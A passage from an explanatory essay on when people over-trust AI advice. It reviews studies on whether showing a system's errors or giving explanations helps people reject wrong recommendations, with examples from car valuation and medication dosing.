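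People can experience a system's errors in practice instead of reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had seen a system fail checked it more afterwards. Vicente and Matute warn that people who see a system fail early may become too reluctant to use it. A trainer could try to avoid this by showing doctors the kinds of cases the program gets wrong alongside the many it gets right.

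### Explanations

Explanations seem to give people both a reason to doubt a recommendation and some of the knowledge they lack. If a program gives its reasons for a dose, a doctor may spot a bad one or learn the fact she needs to work out the right dose. But people may also take an explanation as a sign that the program is competent, and accept wrong recommendations more readily. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no reliable difference to how well people and AI systems performed together.

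Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how explanations might have both effects at once. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. Over the twelve cars, participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one an average of 1.0 times, and a wrong answer for its correct one an average of 0.6 times, so on balance the advice did harm.

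Afterwards, participants rated how clearly the AI had shown its reasoning, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, people who found the reasoning clearer were better at resisting wrong advice, other things being equal. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible, and people with those opinions followed more wrong advice. Adding the three effects gives

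$$-0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173,$$

where the first number is the direct effect of finding the AI clear, the second is its effect through trust in the AI's competence, and the third is its effect through responsibility. The total is positive, so people who found the AI clearer followed more of its wrong advice overall. They also followed more of its right advice, and by almost exactly the same amount (0.174). Feeling that they understood the AI made them more willing to follow it but no more selective.

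This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The figures describe how clear people found the AI, which the researchers couldn't assign at random. People may have called the AI clear and competent because they had just followed its advice. Seeing explanations had only a small correlation (0.105) with giving up correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Matschak and colleagues have better evidence that feeling one understands an AI doesn't protect against its mistakes than that explanations cause people to follow those mistakes.

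Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues defend explanations by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out. *AI Watchdog* summarises their five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task without help. Finding the way out of a maze, for example, may take several minutes, but if somebody draws a route, anyone can see in a few seconds whether it goes through a wall.

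The explanations in the car experiment made little difference, probably because they offered no such shortcut. Knowing which features influenced the AI doesn't tell people whether a car is worth $15,000, so anyone who wanted to check the answer still had to estimate the price themselves.

Making an answer easy to check isn't enough by itself, though. When Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained why the ball cost 10 cents, people could have refuted it with one addition, but most of those who asked for its answer accepted it. In the meals experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have compared the list with the photograph and seen what was missing. But those who saw the recommendation straight away were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. They may not have bothered to check, or may not have realised that they should check the list.

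That suggests combining an explanation that is easy to check with a reason to check it. For the 80-year-old patient, the alert could read "Half dose advised: creatinine 2.4, measured three days ago", with the date in bold. A doctor who had read the nurse's note would see that the program was using an old result. A doctor who hadn't read it would know to look for a newer result. If the result were from today, she would have good reason to accept the alert, so showing the date could help her avoid both accepting bad advice and overriding good advice.
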